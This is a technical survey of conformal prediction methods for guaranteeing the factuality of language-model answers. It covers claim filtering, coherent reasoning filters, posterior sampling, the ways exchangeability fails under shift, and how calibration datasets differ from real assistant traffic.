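| Dataset | Fully correct before filtering | Fully correct after filtering | Claims kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 25–30% | 80% | half |
| Natural Questions | 78% | 93% | three-quarters |
| MATH | 75% | 90% | 90% |

The paper also reports a figure of 95% for MATH, with most of the claims kept. With 50 answers per dataset, a measured rate of 80% has a standard error of nearly six percentage points. Small differences between the datasets could therefore easily be due to chance, but the gain on FActScore is far too large for that.

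Mohri and Hashimoto also split each dataset in half at random 1,000 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. On average, the share of fully correct answers was close to the target, but it varied between splits with a standard deviation of about 0.09. This roughly matches the Beta-Binomial distribution for 25 calibration answers, 25 test answers and no ties, which has a standard deviation of 0.11 at α = 0.2 and 0.07 at α = 0.1. About half of that variance comes from the small test set and the rest from real differences between thresholds. A user who calibrates once on 25 answers with a target of 80% could therefore easily get a true rate of 73% or 88%.

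At the 80% target on FActScore, the system removed about half of the claims from most biographies. It cut the date and place of birth and the award nominations from GPT-4's biography of the Canadian journalist Michael Valpy, for instance, but kept his career at *The Globe and Mail*, his books and his teaching. It removed every claim from a biography of the high jumper Luis Guillermo Rivera and advised the user to try a search engine.

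### Tolerating some false claims

The same paper describes a variant for partial correctness. For each calibration answer, it finds the lowest threshold such that, at that threshold and every higher one, at least a fraction a of the remaining claims are true. The higher thresholds must be checked because the share of true claims can fall as the threshold rises. Calibration then proceeds as before, and with probability at least 1 − α, at least a fraction a of the claims the system keeps are true.

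Mohri and Hashimoto chose a = 0.7 for FActScore, 0.8 for MATH and 0.9 for Natural Questions. The system removed fewer claims with these settings than when every remaining claim had to be correct, but Mohri and Hashimoto describe the gains as small.

The condition on higher thresholds may explain part of this. If the highest-scoring claim in an answer is false, the strictest threshold that keeps anything keeps only that claim, so the system must remove the whole answer, just as it does under full correctness. With a = 0.7, an answer can keep one false claim only if at least three true claims score higher. With a = 0.9, at least nine must score higher, so for answers with fewer than ten claims the rule is the same as full correctness. Partial correctness therefore relaxes the rule for false claims with fairly low scores, but the threshold at strict targets depends mostly on the false claims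 with the highest scores.

### Answers that are correct because they are empty

An empty answer contains no false claims, so it counts as fully correct. A system could therefore reach a target of 80% fully correct answers by emptying 80 of 100 answers and leaving false claims in all the other 20. In *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) make this their main objection to claim filtering and propose four measures that an empty answer can't satisfy.

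The non-empty rate is the share of answers that keep at least one claim. Non-vacuous factuality is the share of those non-empty answers in which every claim is true. Suppose 95% of all answers are fully correct, counting empty answers as correct, but only 20% are non-empty. The 5% that contain a false claim are a quarter of the non-empty answers, so non-vacuous factuality is 75%. The error rate over all questions and the error rate among answered questions are related in the same way.

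The other two measures are sufficient correctness and conditional sufficient correctness. An answer has sufficient correctness if it contains enough correct information to resolve the user's question. The conditional measure counts how many of the answers that were sufficient before filtering are still sufficient afterwards.

Chen and colleagues tested systems that use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which gives the model a reference text along with the question. They assumed perfect retrieval, so the reference always contained what the model needed. They used biographies of 601 people with their Wikipedia pages, about 1,000 MATH problems with background knowledge written by OpenAI's GPT-5-nano, and 1,000 queries from Natural Questions. GPT-5-nano also split the answers into claims, labelled the claims and merged those that remained. To score the claims, Chen and colleagues compared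 open language models with 135 million to 117 billion parameters and two models, with 184 and 356 million parameters, trained only to judge whether one text entails another.

The target for full correctness ranged from 75% to 95%. At the higher targets, every scoring method kept only a limited share of the true claims, and empty answers made the output much less useful. This happens because, as in the calculation with nine answers, a smaller α moves the threshold up to the scores of the most convincing false claims, and few true claims score higher.

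The objection is stronger for these systems than for the ones that Mohri and Hashimoto tested. GPT-4 had to write its biographies without a reference text, so abstaining was the right response if it had no information about a person. In Chen and colleagues' experiments, the reference text always contained the information needed, so an empty answer was a failure.

A better score would keep more true claims, but using a larger model to score claims did not reliably help. Scoring improved with model size in the Llama 3 family but not in SmolLM2, and larger Qwen3 models sometimes did worse than smaller ones. At a target of 95%, the Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion parameters preserved sufficient answers about as well as the one with 32 billion. Giving the scoring model the reference text helped, especially at high targets. Asking for a number instead of a yes or no also helped, as did averaging several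 ratings of the same claim.

On biographies, an entailment model with 184 million parameters scored claims at least as well as the language models did. The paper says it needs more than 100 times less computation than gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, but the paper's own estimates give a factor of about 29. On MATH, scoring with the language models kept more true claims and left fewer answers empty.

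By Chen and colleagues' formulas, conditional sufficient correctness cannot be lower than sufficient correctness, because the two measures have the same numerator and the conditional one divides by a number that is never larger. Chen and colleagues never found it lower, and they take this as a sign that some failures come from the model that writes the answer and not from the filter, but the formulas guarantee that result. The size of the gap is informative, however. It was wider on MATH and Natural Questions than on biographies, so more of the answers on those two datasets were already insufficient before filtering.

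The labels are also uncertain. On a sample of 200 biography claims, GPT-5-nano agreed with two graduate students 76.5% and 77.0% of the time, and the students agreed with each other 73.0% of the time. The model is about as good a judge as one student, but a person would dispute roughly a quarter of its labels. A 95% guarantee that every claim is true therefore means GPT-5-nano would accept every claim in 95% of answers. Agreement rates don't show whether the model more often rejects true claims or accepts false ones, and accepting false ones would weaken the guarantee.

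Chen and colleagues also found that the guarantee fails when the calibration answers come from a different model or when someone plants false claims in the new answers, because both break exchangeability. Empty answers are a separate problem, because they arise even when the guarantee holds exactly. In 2024, Cherian and colleagues proposed addressing this by letting the threshold and the promised level depend on the prompt. Other methods change which parts of an answer the system removes, or have it choose among complete answers instead of removing parts.

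### Keeping the steps that an argument needs

A biography is still readable after one sentence is removed, but a mathematical argument may not be. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (Rubin-Toles, Gambhir and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a problem about points on a straight line. The model wrote the slope in two ways, set the two expressions equal and solved for an unknown. Filtering claims one at a time removed the second expression, which was true, but kept the step that set the two equal. Every remaining claim was correct, but a reader could not follow the argument.

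Rubin-Toles and colleagues therefore require more than that every claim be correct. They call an answer coherently factual if each claim follows from the question, accepted background knowledge and the claims before it. Whether a claim follows depends on the reader, since a professional mathematician needs fewer steps than a schoolchild. The researchers leave that judgment to the people who label the data.

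One method uses a graph of the claims, drawn by GPT-4o, with an arrow from each claim to those that depend on it. Each claim gets a risk score, which is higher the less often the claim appears across five samples. For a given threshold, the system selects the claims with risk at or below it, then drops any that depend on a claim it did not select. Suppose the second and third steps of a proof have risks of 0.6 and 0.2, and the third depends on the second. With a threshold of 0.3, a filter that ignored the graph would keep the third step without the second. This method drops both, and keeps both once the threshold reaches 0.6.

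Raising the risk threshold keeps more claims, so an answer with n claims yields at most n + 1 partial answers, each longer than the last. For each calibration answer, the method records the risk at which the partial answer first stops being coherently factual. It then ranks these risks and chooses a threshold from them as usual, so that a new filtered answer is coherently factual with probability at least 1 − α.

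This guarantee holds even if the graphs are poor, as long as the labels describe whole partial answers. Labelling every partial answer takes a lot of work, so Rubin-Toles and colleagues calibrated on labels for single claims, which give the right result only if the graph is right. They then checked the filtered answers against human judgments of whole partial answers. On MATH, the answers met their targets, but those from Mohri and Hashimoto's method did not under the coherent standard. On a second dataset of word problems, calibration was slightly off.

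A variant of the method also averages each claim's risk with the median risk of the claims that depend on it, so a claim's risk rises if everything derived from it looks doubtful. This helped most at strict targets, where the system could reach very high factuality and still keep at least 40% of the claims.

The experiments reused GPT-4's answers to the MATH problems from Mohri and Hashimoto. At 90% coherent factuality the system kept close to 80% of the claims, and at 85% it kept nearly 90%. Mohri and Hashimoto had kept about 90% of the claims at 90% correctness, but they used the weaker standard.

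Filtering for coherence did not make the answers more complete. At α = 0.1, 64% of the error-free answers contained the correct final answer, the same share as when claims were filtered one at a time. The other 36% were either empty or gave a sound argument that stopped before the final answer.

A partial solution may still be useful as a starting point. Rubin-Toles and colleagues gave the filtered answers back to the model with the original problem and asked it to complete the solution. Without a partial solution, the model made an error on 28% of the problems. At α = 0.05, the error rate fell to 10% with coherent partial solutions, but only to 26% when claims were filtered one at a time. At α = 0.15, the rates were 14% and 19%, respectively. The results are promising, but the set of problems was small, and the completed solutions carry no guarantee because the threshold was calibrated for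 the partial ones.

The method also depends on having a sensible graph. The first ten graphs from GPT-4o all had the properties that the theory requires for tight calibration, but only four of the first ten from Llama 3.1 70B did. GPT-4o had trouble with long solutions, and its graphs for biographies were nonsensical because the facts in a biography mostly don't depend on one another.

Mo, Tan and Zhang (2026), in *Though Language Models Err While They Strive*, extend the idea by having the model rewrite a failed step instead of deleting it. They report 50.1% accuracy on a physics benchmark, but they give GPT-4's accuracy on it as both 45.8% and 43.5%, so the size of the improvement is unclear.

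### Choosing among complete answers

A filter can only take things away from the answer it receives, even if the model would have written a better answer on another attempt. Emmenegger, Olausson and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling*, therefore calibrate the distribution from which the system draws its answers. In their implementation, the system handles a question as follows:

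1. Sample 20 complete answers from the model.
2. Have a second model rate its confidence in each claim, assuming that the earlier claims in the same answer are correct, and multiply these ratings to get a score for the whole answer.
3. Discard the answers that score below the threshold.
4. Draw one of the remaining answers at random, with a fixed chance weight β on abstaining instead.

With β = 0.1, abstention has a weight of 0.1 and each of the 20 answers has a weight of 0.9/20 = 0.045. If all 20 answers pass the threshold, the system abstains 10% of the time. If ten pass, the probability of abstaining is 0.1/(0.1 + 0.45), or 18%. If only one passes, it is 69%, and if none do, the system always abstains. A stricter threshold therefore increases abstention mainly on questions where the model rarely writes a high-scoring answer.

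Calibrating the threshold requires labels for all 20 answers to each calibration question. The loss for a question is the probability that the draw produces an answer with at least one false claim. This loss can rise with the threshold. If ten answers pass and two contain false claims, the loss is 0.09/0.55, or 16.4%. If a slightly higher threshold discards one of the correct answers, the loss becomes 0.09/0.505, or 17.8%. Emmenegger and colleagues therefore replace the loss at each threshold with the largest loss at that threshold or any higher one. The replacement never increases as the threshold rises, so conformal risk control applies, and the probability that the system gives an answer with a false claim is at most α. Using the share of false claims in an answer as the loss would limit the average share of false claims in the same way.

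This finite-sample guarantee applies to systems that, like this one, draw from a fixed number of samples. If a system uses some other method to sample from the model's full distribution of high-scoring answers, the guarantee holds only in the limit as the number of samples per calibration question grows.

The experiments used 682 biographies and 500 MATH problems. Llama 3.3 70B wrote the answers, GPT-4o scored the claims, and GPT-5.4, a later OpenAI model, provided the labels. Emmenegger and colleagues compared their method with their own version of Mohri and Hashimoto's filter, which treats each sentence as a claim. Both methods met their targets.

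On MATH, the new method was clearly more useful than the filter. An answer counted as complete if it reached the correct result, and abstentions counted as incomplete. For targets of 60% and above, the filter produced incomplete answers at very high rates, while the new method did so much less often. When the new method did not abstain, the share of its answers that were complete rose with the target, because the answers that passed a stricter threshold were whole solutions to problems the model could solve.

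When the new method answered, its biographies contained more claims than the filtered ones, and at high targets GPT-5.4 rated them as more complete and helpful. But the new method abstained more often, and when the ratings included abstentions, the filter scored higher. GPT-5.4 apparently rated heavily cut biographies above refusals, which human readers might not do.

Biographies from the new method were also slightly more likely to contain a false claim when the system did not abstain. Both methods limit the same error rate over all questions, so a method that answers more questions can spread its permitted errors over more answers. A filtered biography with two safe claims counts as an answer and lowers the error rate among answers, although it may tell the user very little.

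The method requires 20 complete answers to every question, a score for every claim in them, and many labels. With 450 MATH problems for calibration, GPT-5.4 had to judge 9,000 solutions, whereas Mohri and Hashimoto labelled 50 answers per dataset by hand. Few users could collect 9,000 human judgments, so a language model would usually have to provide most of the labels, and any wrong answers it accepted would count as correct in the guarantee.

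## Exchangeability and the ways it fails

Every method described so far sets a threshold on one collection of questions and applies it to others. Suppose an operator calibrates a system at 10% and then promises that at most 10% of its users' questions will get a wrong answer. The promise needs five premises:

1. The users' questions come from the same source as the calibration questions.
2. The right answers have not changed since someone labelled them.
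3. The model and its settings are the same.
4. The users count the same answers as wrong as the labelling rule did.
5. The questions do not depend on one another in a way that their order reveals.

If all five premises hold, the calibration questions and each new question are exchangeable, meaning that they are equally probable in any order, and the error rate is at most 10% on average over calibration sets. If a premise fails, this limit is no longer guaranteed. The error rate may still be below 10%, but the operator cannot know that without labelling new questions.

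### The premises one by one

Exchangeability can fail when the calibration questions come from a different source than the questions users ask. A travel company might calibrate on questions its staff wrote about famous destinations, while its customers ask about small airports and ferry timetables. Each question has the same right answer as before, but the mix of questions is different, which statisticians call covariate shift. The error rate rises if confident wrong answers are more common among the customers' questions. If they are rarer, the error rate falls and stays within the target, but the system abstains more often than it needs to. The guarantee still holds if the system does much worse on some kinds of question than on others, as long as each kind is as common in use as in calibration.

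**Concept shift.** In concept shift, the question stays the same but its right answer changes. For example, Estonia raised its standard rate of value-added tax from 22% to 24% in July 2025, so a system calibrated in June that answers "22%" was right then and wrong a month later. Agreement between the model's samples can't reveal the shift, because the model has not changed and its samples agree as much as before. Suppose the system answers 80 of every 100 questions, 70 of them correctly. If 4% of those correct answers go out of date, wrong answers rise from 10% to 12.8% of all questions. Changed answers add no errors on questions where the system abstains.

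Label shift makes some answers more common while the questions that go with each answer stay the same. A fact-checking service would face it if false claims became more frequent before an election but looked no different from earlier false claims.

**Same model and settings.** A provider may replace the model behind an unchanged product name, and an engineer may edit the prompt or compress the weights. Even a more accurate model can push the error rate above the target. Suppose the old model was wrong on 20% of questions, and half of its wrong answers had enough matching samples to pass the threshold, for an error rate of 10%. If the new model is wrong on 15% of questions but repeats its errors more consistently, so that 80% of them pass, the error rate is 12%. Random variation in the settings is harmless if its distribution is the same in calibration and in use. A provider that sends a third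 of all questions to a compressed model in both phases keeps the guarantee for the two models combined, although the compressed model alone may exceed the target.

The marginal guarantee applies only to correctness under the labelling rule, which may be looser than a user's standard. Suppose the rule accepts "October 1998" when the reference is "1 October 1998", but a user filling in a legal form needs the day. If the system's error rate is 10% under the rule, and its answers are correct only to the month on another 3% of questions, its error rate is 13% by the user's standard, even though the guarantee still holds.

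Exchangeability fails when the order of the data carries information, as it does under gradual drift. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022) show the effect in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, using records of electricity use in Australia. Standard conformal intervals had a target coverage of 90%, but their actual coverage fell far below that for a substantial period. The questions put to a question-answering system could also drift as its users' interests change.

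Exchangeability can also fail when several calibration questions come from the same person. Suppose 11 people supply nine calibration questions each, and all of a person's questions get the same nonconformity score. With 99 questions and α = 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, which belongs to the person with the tenth smallest of the 11 scores. A new person's score is equally likely to take any of 12 ranks, so it falls at or below the threshold with probability 10/12, or 83%, which is below the 90% target. The 99 questions contain only 11 separate pieces of information. They are not exchangeable with the new question, because they come in groups of nine and the new question belongs to none of those groups.

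Other kinds of dependence are harmless, such as dependence between the claims in one answer or between questions that share a random circumstance. For example, if an operator picks one hospital at random and takes both the calibration questions and the later questions from it, the questions share a hospital but are still exchangeable.

Any shift affects coverage only through the distribution of the scores, as Correia and Louizos (2025) point out in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. For example, if users phrase their questions differently but correct and incorrect answers still get the same scores as before, coverage doesn't change.

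### When only the mix changes

A system can miss its target even if it performs as well as before on every kind of question. Suppose that at the calibrated threshold the system answers 90% of easy questions and 60% of hard ones. It gives wrong answers to 4% of all easy questions and 34% of all hard ones, counting those it doesn't answer. The calibration set is 80% easy and 20% hard, but 60% of the questions in use are hard.

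| Per 1,000 questions | Calibration mix | Mix in use |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 800 | 400 |
| Hard questions | 200 | 600 |
| Wrong answers to easy questions | 32 | 16 |
| Wrong answers to hard questions | 68 | 204 |
| All wrong answers | 100 (10%) | 220 (22%) |
| Questions answered | 840 | 720 |
| Wrong, of answered questions | 11.9% | 30.6% |

The error rate over all questions rises from 10% to 22%. If h is the share of hard questions, the error rate is 4% + 30% × h, so it exceeds the 10% target when h is above 20%. With 10% hard questions, the error rate would be 7%.

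The system abstains on 28% of questions in the new mix, compared with 16% in the old one. An operator who watched only the abstention rate might wrongly conclude that the system was handling the harder questions by abstaining more often. More calibration data from the old mix would not help.

Cheung, Veeraraghavan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Certification of Reasoning Trace Prefixes*, measured a difference of this kind. Their method keeps the opening steps of a model's written reasoning, up to the first one whose risk score exceeds a threshold. The target is that the kept steps contain a labelled error in at most 5% of cases. The researchers used one threshold for arithmetic problems at four levels of complexity. The error rate was 2.3% and 2.2% at the two lower levels, 5.6% at the next and 7.3% at the highest. The levels were about equally common in the test data, so the average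 was about 4.3% and the method met its target. It would miss the target for a user who brought only problems of the highest complexity.

### A bound on the lost coverage

Barber and colleagues bound the damage without any assumption about how the examples depend on one another. Let Z be the sequence of n calibration examples followed by the new one, and let Zⁱ be the same sequence after the new example and calibration example i have swapped places. The bound uses the total variation distance d(Z, Zⁱ), the largest difference between the probabilities that the two sequences' distributions give to any event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they have no overlap. Then

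lost coverage ≤ Σ wᵢ d(Z, Zⁱ) / (1 + Σ wᵢ)

where the lost coverage is the target 1 − α minus the actual coverage, and wᵢ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user gives to calibration example i in advance. Ordinary split conformal prediction sets every weight to 1, so the bound is then the sum of the n distances divided by n + 1. If the examples are exchangeable, a swap changes nothing, every distance is 0, and the usual guarantee returns.

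The bound depends only on the effect of swapping two examples. In a noisy series that drifts slowly, such a swap may be almost undetectable although a full reshuffle would be obvious, so the bound can be small even when the series is far from exchangeable.

If the examples are independent, d(Z, Zⁱ) is at most 2d − d², where d is the distance between the distributions of a single calibration example and the new one. In the example with easy and hard questions, 40% of the probability moves from easy questions to hard ones, so d is 0.4 and the bound on each swap is 0.8 − 0.16 = 0.64. The result also applies to an abstaining system if "coverage" means the share of questions that do not get a wrong answer, because the abstention threshold is also a ranked calibration score. With a large calibration set and a 10% target, the upper bound on the error rate is 74%, while the true rate is 22%.

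Correia and Louizos use a simpler argument when all the calibration questions come from one source. The same procedure's error rates on the two sources can differ by at most d, so the error rate here is at most about 50%. That bound is still too loose for an operator with a 10% target.

Comparing scores instead of whole examples gives tighter bounds on the loss of coverage. Barber and colleagues prove a version of their result that uses distances between sequences of scores, so a change in the topic or wording of the questions does not increase the bound if it does not affect the scores. *On a Probability Inequality for Order Statistics* (2026) replaces total variation with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest difference between two distributions in the share of scores below any one threshold. This distance is often much smaller. In one of the paper's examples, the bound based on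 total variation tends to 2, which is uninformative because coverage cannot fall by more than 1.

### Why the distances are rarely known for text

Computing the total variation distance between two sources requires the probability of every possible question under each source. Nobody has these probabilities for text, and Correia and Louizos call it impractical to estimate the distance without them. Two samples of 1,000 questions from the same source, for instance, would share few questions word for word, so comparing the question frequencies would give a distance close to 1, although the true distance is 0.

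Sorting the questions into kinds avoids this problem but can underestimate the distance. If the share of hard questions rises from 20% to 60%, the distance is at least 0.4. It may be larger, because the hard questions in use could differ from those in the calibration set. Sorting therefore gives only a lower limit on the distance, while a guarantee needs an upper limit.

Scores are single numbers, so their distributions are much easier to compare. But a prediction set's guarantee depends on the scores of correct answers, and an abstention rule's guarantee depends on the scores of wrong answers. Identifying either group of scores in the deployed system requires labels. An operator with enough labelled questions from users could measure the error rate directly and would not need the bound.

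Correia and Louizos also derive a bound that needs no labels from the new source. For each new case, they score all possible answers and bound the correct answer's unknown score, for example by the lowest and highest of these scores. This suits their experiments on image classification, where the list of classes is fixed, but free text has no such list. A cruder version for an abstaining system assumes first that all its answers are right, then that all are wrong. If the system answers 72% of its users' questions, its error rate across all questions is between 0% and 72%.

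### Claims from another model and planted claims

Because the bounds help so little with text, most of the evidence comes from experiments that calibrate under one set of conditions and test under another. Chen and colleagues ran such experiments on claim filtering, using biographies, search questions and maths problems. Their results for biographies and search questions are the most direct evidence about factual claims.

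In one experiment, Chen and colleagues tested the filter on answers from three small open models (Qwen3-4B, Llama-3.2-3B and SmolLM2-360M). They calibrated it first on 50 queries answered by the model under test, and then on 50 that GPT-4 had answered and Mohri and Hashimoto had labelled. With Qwen3-4B and the GPT-4 calibration set, the share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially when the target was high, and the drop was large on the maths problems. Some scores from entailment models met the target, but only because the filter also removed many more true claims. These scores behaved differently when one of the other two models wrote the answers.

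The two calibration sets differed in more than the model. GPT-4 had answered from memory, and two people had labelled its answers by hand. The open models had a reference text, and GPT-5-nano labelled their claims. The old labels did not transfer, but we can't tell from the experiment which premise failed, because any of these differences could have lowered the share of correct answers. With only 50 calibration answers, coverage at a 90% target also has a standard deviation of about four percentage points across calibration sets, so a small drop could be due to chance.

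In another experiment, Chen and colleagues left the calibration answers unchanged and replaced 10%, 25% or 50% of the true claims in each test answer with false ones. GPT-5-nano wrote each false claim by altering a true one, given the query and the reference text. The researchers asked the model whether it might have produced the claim itself, and generated a new one if it answered no. The share of fully correct biographies fell sharply as the replacement rate rose. That share could recover at very high targets, but only with a heavy loss of true claims.

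Even the 10% rate is a severe test, because full correctness allows no false claims. At that rate, an answer with ten true claims has one false claim added, which the researchers selected for being plausible. An answer that needed no filtering before is now incorrect unless the filter removes that claim. The experiment therefore resembles a deliberate attack more than the ordinary drift of a model's errors.

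Chen and colleagues then planted false claims in the calibration answers as well, keeping the rate in the test answers at 25%. A calibration rate of 10% still left the share of correct biographies far below the target, while rates of 25% and 50% raised it. The theory predicts this, because at 25% the two sets match again and at 50% the calibration set is harder than the test set. But many more answers were left empty, because the scores could not separate the planted claims from true ones and the filter had to remove both.

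### Transfer tests on related tasks

Three other papers from 2026 report exact figures for mismatched calibration, but none measures how many false claims reach a reader. In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) kept the questions and each trained model fixed and changed only the settings used to run the model. They tested eight models with up to about 7 billion parameters on four multiple-choice or classification benchmarks. They ran each model in 12 configurations, combining three levels of numerical precision with four temperatures from 0.5 to 2. Quantization lowers the precision by storing the model's weights in fewer bits, and the temperature controls how evenly the model spreads probability over its options.

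Cheung and colleagues tested how well their filter for reasoning steps transfers between two kinds of maths problem. They trained the risk score and set the threshold on arithmetic expressions, then applied both to the word problems in GSM8K. They also repeated the test in the other direction.

In *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Jenkins and Cardei (2026) select two sets of passages for each factual claim. One should include at least one passage that supports the claim, and the other at least one that contradicts it. The guarantee covers the inclusion of such a passage, not the truth of the claim, and applies only if one is among the candidates. They transferred the threshold for supporting passages between FEVER and VitaminC, two fact-checking datasets based on Wikipedia.

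In the table, "matched" means that calibration used the same dataset and settings as the test.

| Calibration → test | What the figure counts | Target | Matched | Mismatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Other settings → 4-bit weights at temperature 0.5, on MMLU-Pro | Sets with the correct option | At least 90% | 90.2% | 63.9% on average, 50.8% at worst |
| Arithmetic → GSM8K | Kept reasoning with an error | At most 5% | 5.1% | 14.8% |
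| GSM8K → arithmetic | Kept reasoning with an error | At most 5% | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| FEVER → VitaminC | Sets with a supporting passage | At least 90% | 91.9% | 77.9% |
| VitaminC → FEVER | Sets with a supporting passage | At least 90% | 83.3% | 93.5% |

**Settings.** Of the four benchmarks Doula and Mühlhäuser tested, MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice benchmark, had the largest loss of coverage. With the same deployed settings, mismatched calibration gave an average coverage of 82.7% on CommonsenseQA and 86.3% on DBpedia-14, a classification task. On the fourth benchmark, coverage stayed within a few points of the target. Coverage also varied greatly between models. When the researchers kept the 4-bit weights and averaged over the deployed temperatures, coverage on DBpedia-14 with the worst calibration settings ranged from 22% to 89% across models.

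To see the effect of temperature, suppose a model gives a wrong option 62% and the correct option 38% at temperature 2. At temperature 0.5, it gives them 88% and 12%. The ranking is the same, but a threshold that admits every option with at least 30% includes the correct one only at the higher temperature. Of the 11 mismatched configurations behind the 63.9% average, nine differ from the deployed one in temperature, so the figure probably reflects temperature more than quantization. Doula and Mühlhäuser conclude that either can cause a loss, but their averages do not cleanly separate the two effects because the calibration settings varied in both temperature and quantization.

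Their experiments did not cover scores from repeated samples, but temperature affects those too. Take a question with two possible one-token answers, where the model samples the wrong one 60% of the time at temperature 1. The probability that at least seven of ten samples are wrong is then 38%. At temperature 0.5, the model samples the wrong answer 69% of the time, and that probability rises to 63%. An operator who calibrated a threshold of seven matching samples at temperature 1 and then lowered the temperature would accept more of these wrong answers.

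**Reasoning steps.** The rule learned on arithmetic had nearly three times its permitted error rate on GSM8K, while the reverse transfer stayed close to the target. The reverse result is less reassuring than it looks because only 8.3% of the arithmetic solutions contained a labelled error, so even keeping every step would have given an error rate of 8.3%. By the counts in the paper, about 21% of the GSM8K solutions contained one, which left much more room for the rate to rise. These results concern mathematical steps, and a similar asymmetry in factual claims would depend on how often a model errs in each subject.

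**Evidence sets.** The thresholds explain the direction of the errors in Jenkins and Cardei's transfer test. A passage enters the set if an entailment model's probability that it supports the claim meets the threshold, which is 0.08 after calibration on VitaminC and about 0.60 after calibration on FEVER. The FEVER threshold excludes many of VitaminC's supporting passages, while the VitaminC threshold admits more of FEVER's than the coverage target requires. A transfer can therefore exceed its coverage target by luck, even when the reverse transfer misses it by 12 points.

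On FEVER, the order of the claims alone also affected coverage. When Jenkins and Cardei took the calibration and test claims in file order, coverage was only 83.3%, against a target of 90%. When they shuffled the claims, coverage averaged 88.6% over five draws. The test set had 479 claims with support, so a single run on exchangeable data would typically miss the target by about two points. Chance therefore does not easily explain 83.3%, but an average of 88.6% is not clearly too low. Jenkins and Cardei suspect that the claims differ systematically between Wikipedia pages.

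They also ran a small pilot with a complete system, which searched 15,000 passages to answer 60 questions. A language model wrote the answers and split them into 194 claims. Every claim in the calibration data came with passages that supported or contradicted it, but in the pilot the search found no supporting passage for 176 claims, many of which were remarks by the model about missing context. The guarantee for supporting passages therefore applied to only 18 claims, and the system included a supporting passage for 17 of them. The system did not abstain on any of the 142 claims for which the search found no evidence either way.

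## Calibration questions compared with the questions assistants receive

Calibration needs labelled questions, and many of the experiments described so far took theirs from four public English-language datasets. Every question in them stands alone and has an answer or reference text that existed before any model tried it.

| Dataset | Year | Origin of the questions | Form | Reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
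| TriviaQA | 2017 | Quiz enthusiasts | Trivia question | Short answer, with accepted variants |
| Natural Questions | 2019 | People searching on Google | Search query | Answer from a Wikipedia page |
| Temporal Sequences | 2022 | A program | Puzzle about a person's day | The one free time slot |
| FActScore | 2023 | One template with 500 names | Request for a biography | The person's Wikipedia article |

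Natural Questions comes closest to real use, because its queries came from people who wanted the answers. But they were using a search engine, and someone who expects a list of links may phrase a question differently from someone who expects a reply. Quiz writers already know the answer and look for facts that leave little room for argument. The FActScore requests are identical to one another except for the name. Each answer in Temporal Sequences follows from the puzzle and not from facts about the world, so Gemini Pro's results on it concern deduction. For TriviaQA and Temporal Sequences, Abbasi-Yadkori and colleagues gave the model a one-line instruction and the question, with no earlier conversation.

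### What people use assistants for

Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, had a language model sort about 1.1 million messages by topic, so no person had to read them. The messages came from consumer accounts between May 2024 and June 2025. By the end of that period, about 29% were requests for practical guidance, 24% for help with writing and 24% for information. Images and other media accounted for just over 7%, and technical help for around 5%.

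Chatterji and colleagues count a question about the Boston Marathon's qualifying times as seeking information, because the times are the same for everyone. They count a request for a training plan for one particular runner as practical guidance. This distinction matters for calibration because only the first request has a reference answer that someone could write down in advance. At most about a quarter of the messages therefore resemble a TriviaQA question, and that quarter also includes requests for recipes and shopping advice.

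These shares give a lower limit on the total variation distance between the two sources. If every TriviaQA question counts as seeking information, that category makes up 100% of the calibration set but 24% of the messages in use, so the distance is at least 0.76. Correia and Louizos's bound adds this distance to the target, so for a system with a 10% target, the bound is at least 86%. An operator could apply the abstention rule only to messages that seek information, but the distance within that category would still be unknown.

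The mix of requests also changes quickly. Between July 2024 and July 2025, writing fell from 36% to 24% of ChatGPT messages and technical help from 12% to about 5%, while requests for information rose from 14% to 24%. Writing and technical help fell by 19 percentage points in total, so a calibration set that exactly matched ChatGPT's traffic in July 2024 would have been at a distance of at least 0.19 from its traffic a year later.

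Part of this change can come from people who already use the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that, six months after signing up, users sent 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. It also reports that over half of active users write mainly in a language other than English, most commonly Spanish, Portuguese or Arabic. A threshold calibrated on any of the four datasets is based only on English questions.

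### Who is missing from the usage data

Chatterji and colleagues left out business and education accounts, people under 18, logged-out users, deleted conversations and anyone who had opted out of sharing messages for training. OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) continues their work to September 2026 but still covers only accounts that individuals manage. OpenAI warns that this series probably underrepresents business and technical use. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), practical guidance, writing and information-seeking were still the leading uses in the series in the second quarter of 2026, while multimedia had reached 7.8% of messages.

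The mix of questions varies between products. Information inquiries and the refinement of existing content make up almost 60% of prompts in Microsoft's workplace assistant, M365 Copilot Chat, while chat or entertainment makes up only a little over 2% (*AI in the Enterprise*, 2026). Anthropic put coding at 36% of its sample of Claude use in its Economic Index report of September 2025, whereas Chatterji and colleagues found programming in 4.2% of ChatGPT messages. The two companies classify use differently, but a gap that large is unlikely to come from definitions alone. The gap may not last, since coding tasks are moving out of the Claude.ai chat product and into automated workflows, and the uses of the chat product are becoming more varied, according to Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026).

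Questions also differ by country. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) examines conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Personal use accounts for between 55% and 64% of conversations in each country, and health and wellness is prominent in all four. Nigerians also often ask about current affairs, Pakistanis about religion and translation between Urdu and English, and Brazilians seek help with self-reflection. The Indian sample is young and includes many students, so even national figures don't represent everyone in a country.

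Outside researchers cannot read the messages behind most of these statistics, so they rely on two public collections of about a million conversations each. For WildChat, researchers offered free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 between April 2023 and May 2024 to people who agreed to the release of their conversations. LMSYS-Chat-1M covers April to August 2023. *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions* (Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher, 2025) reports that query length in LMSYS-Chat-1M was 3 words at the 10th percentile and 156 at the 95th.

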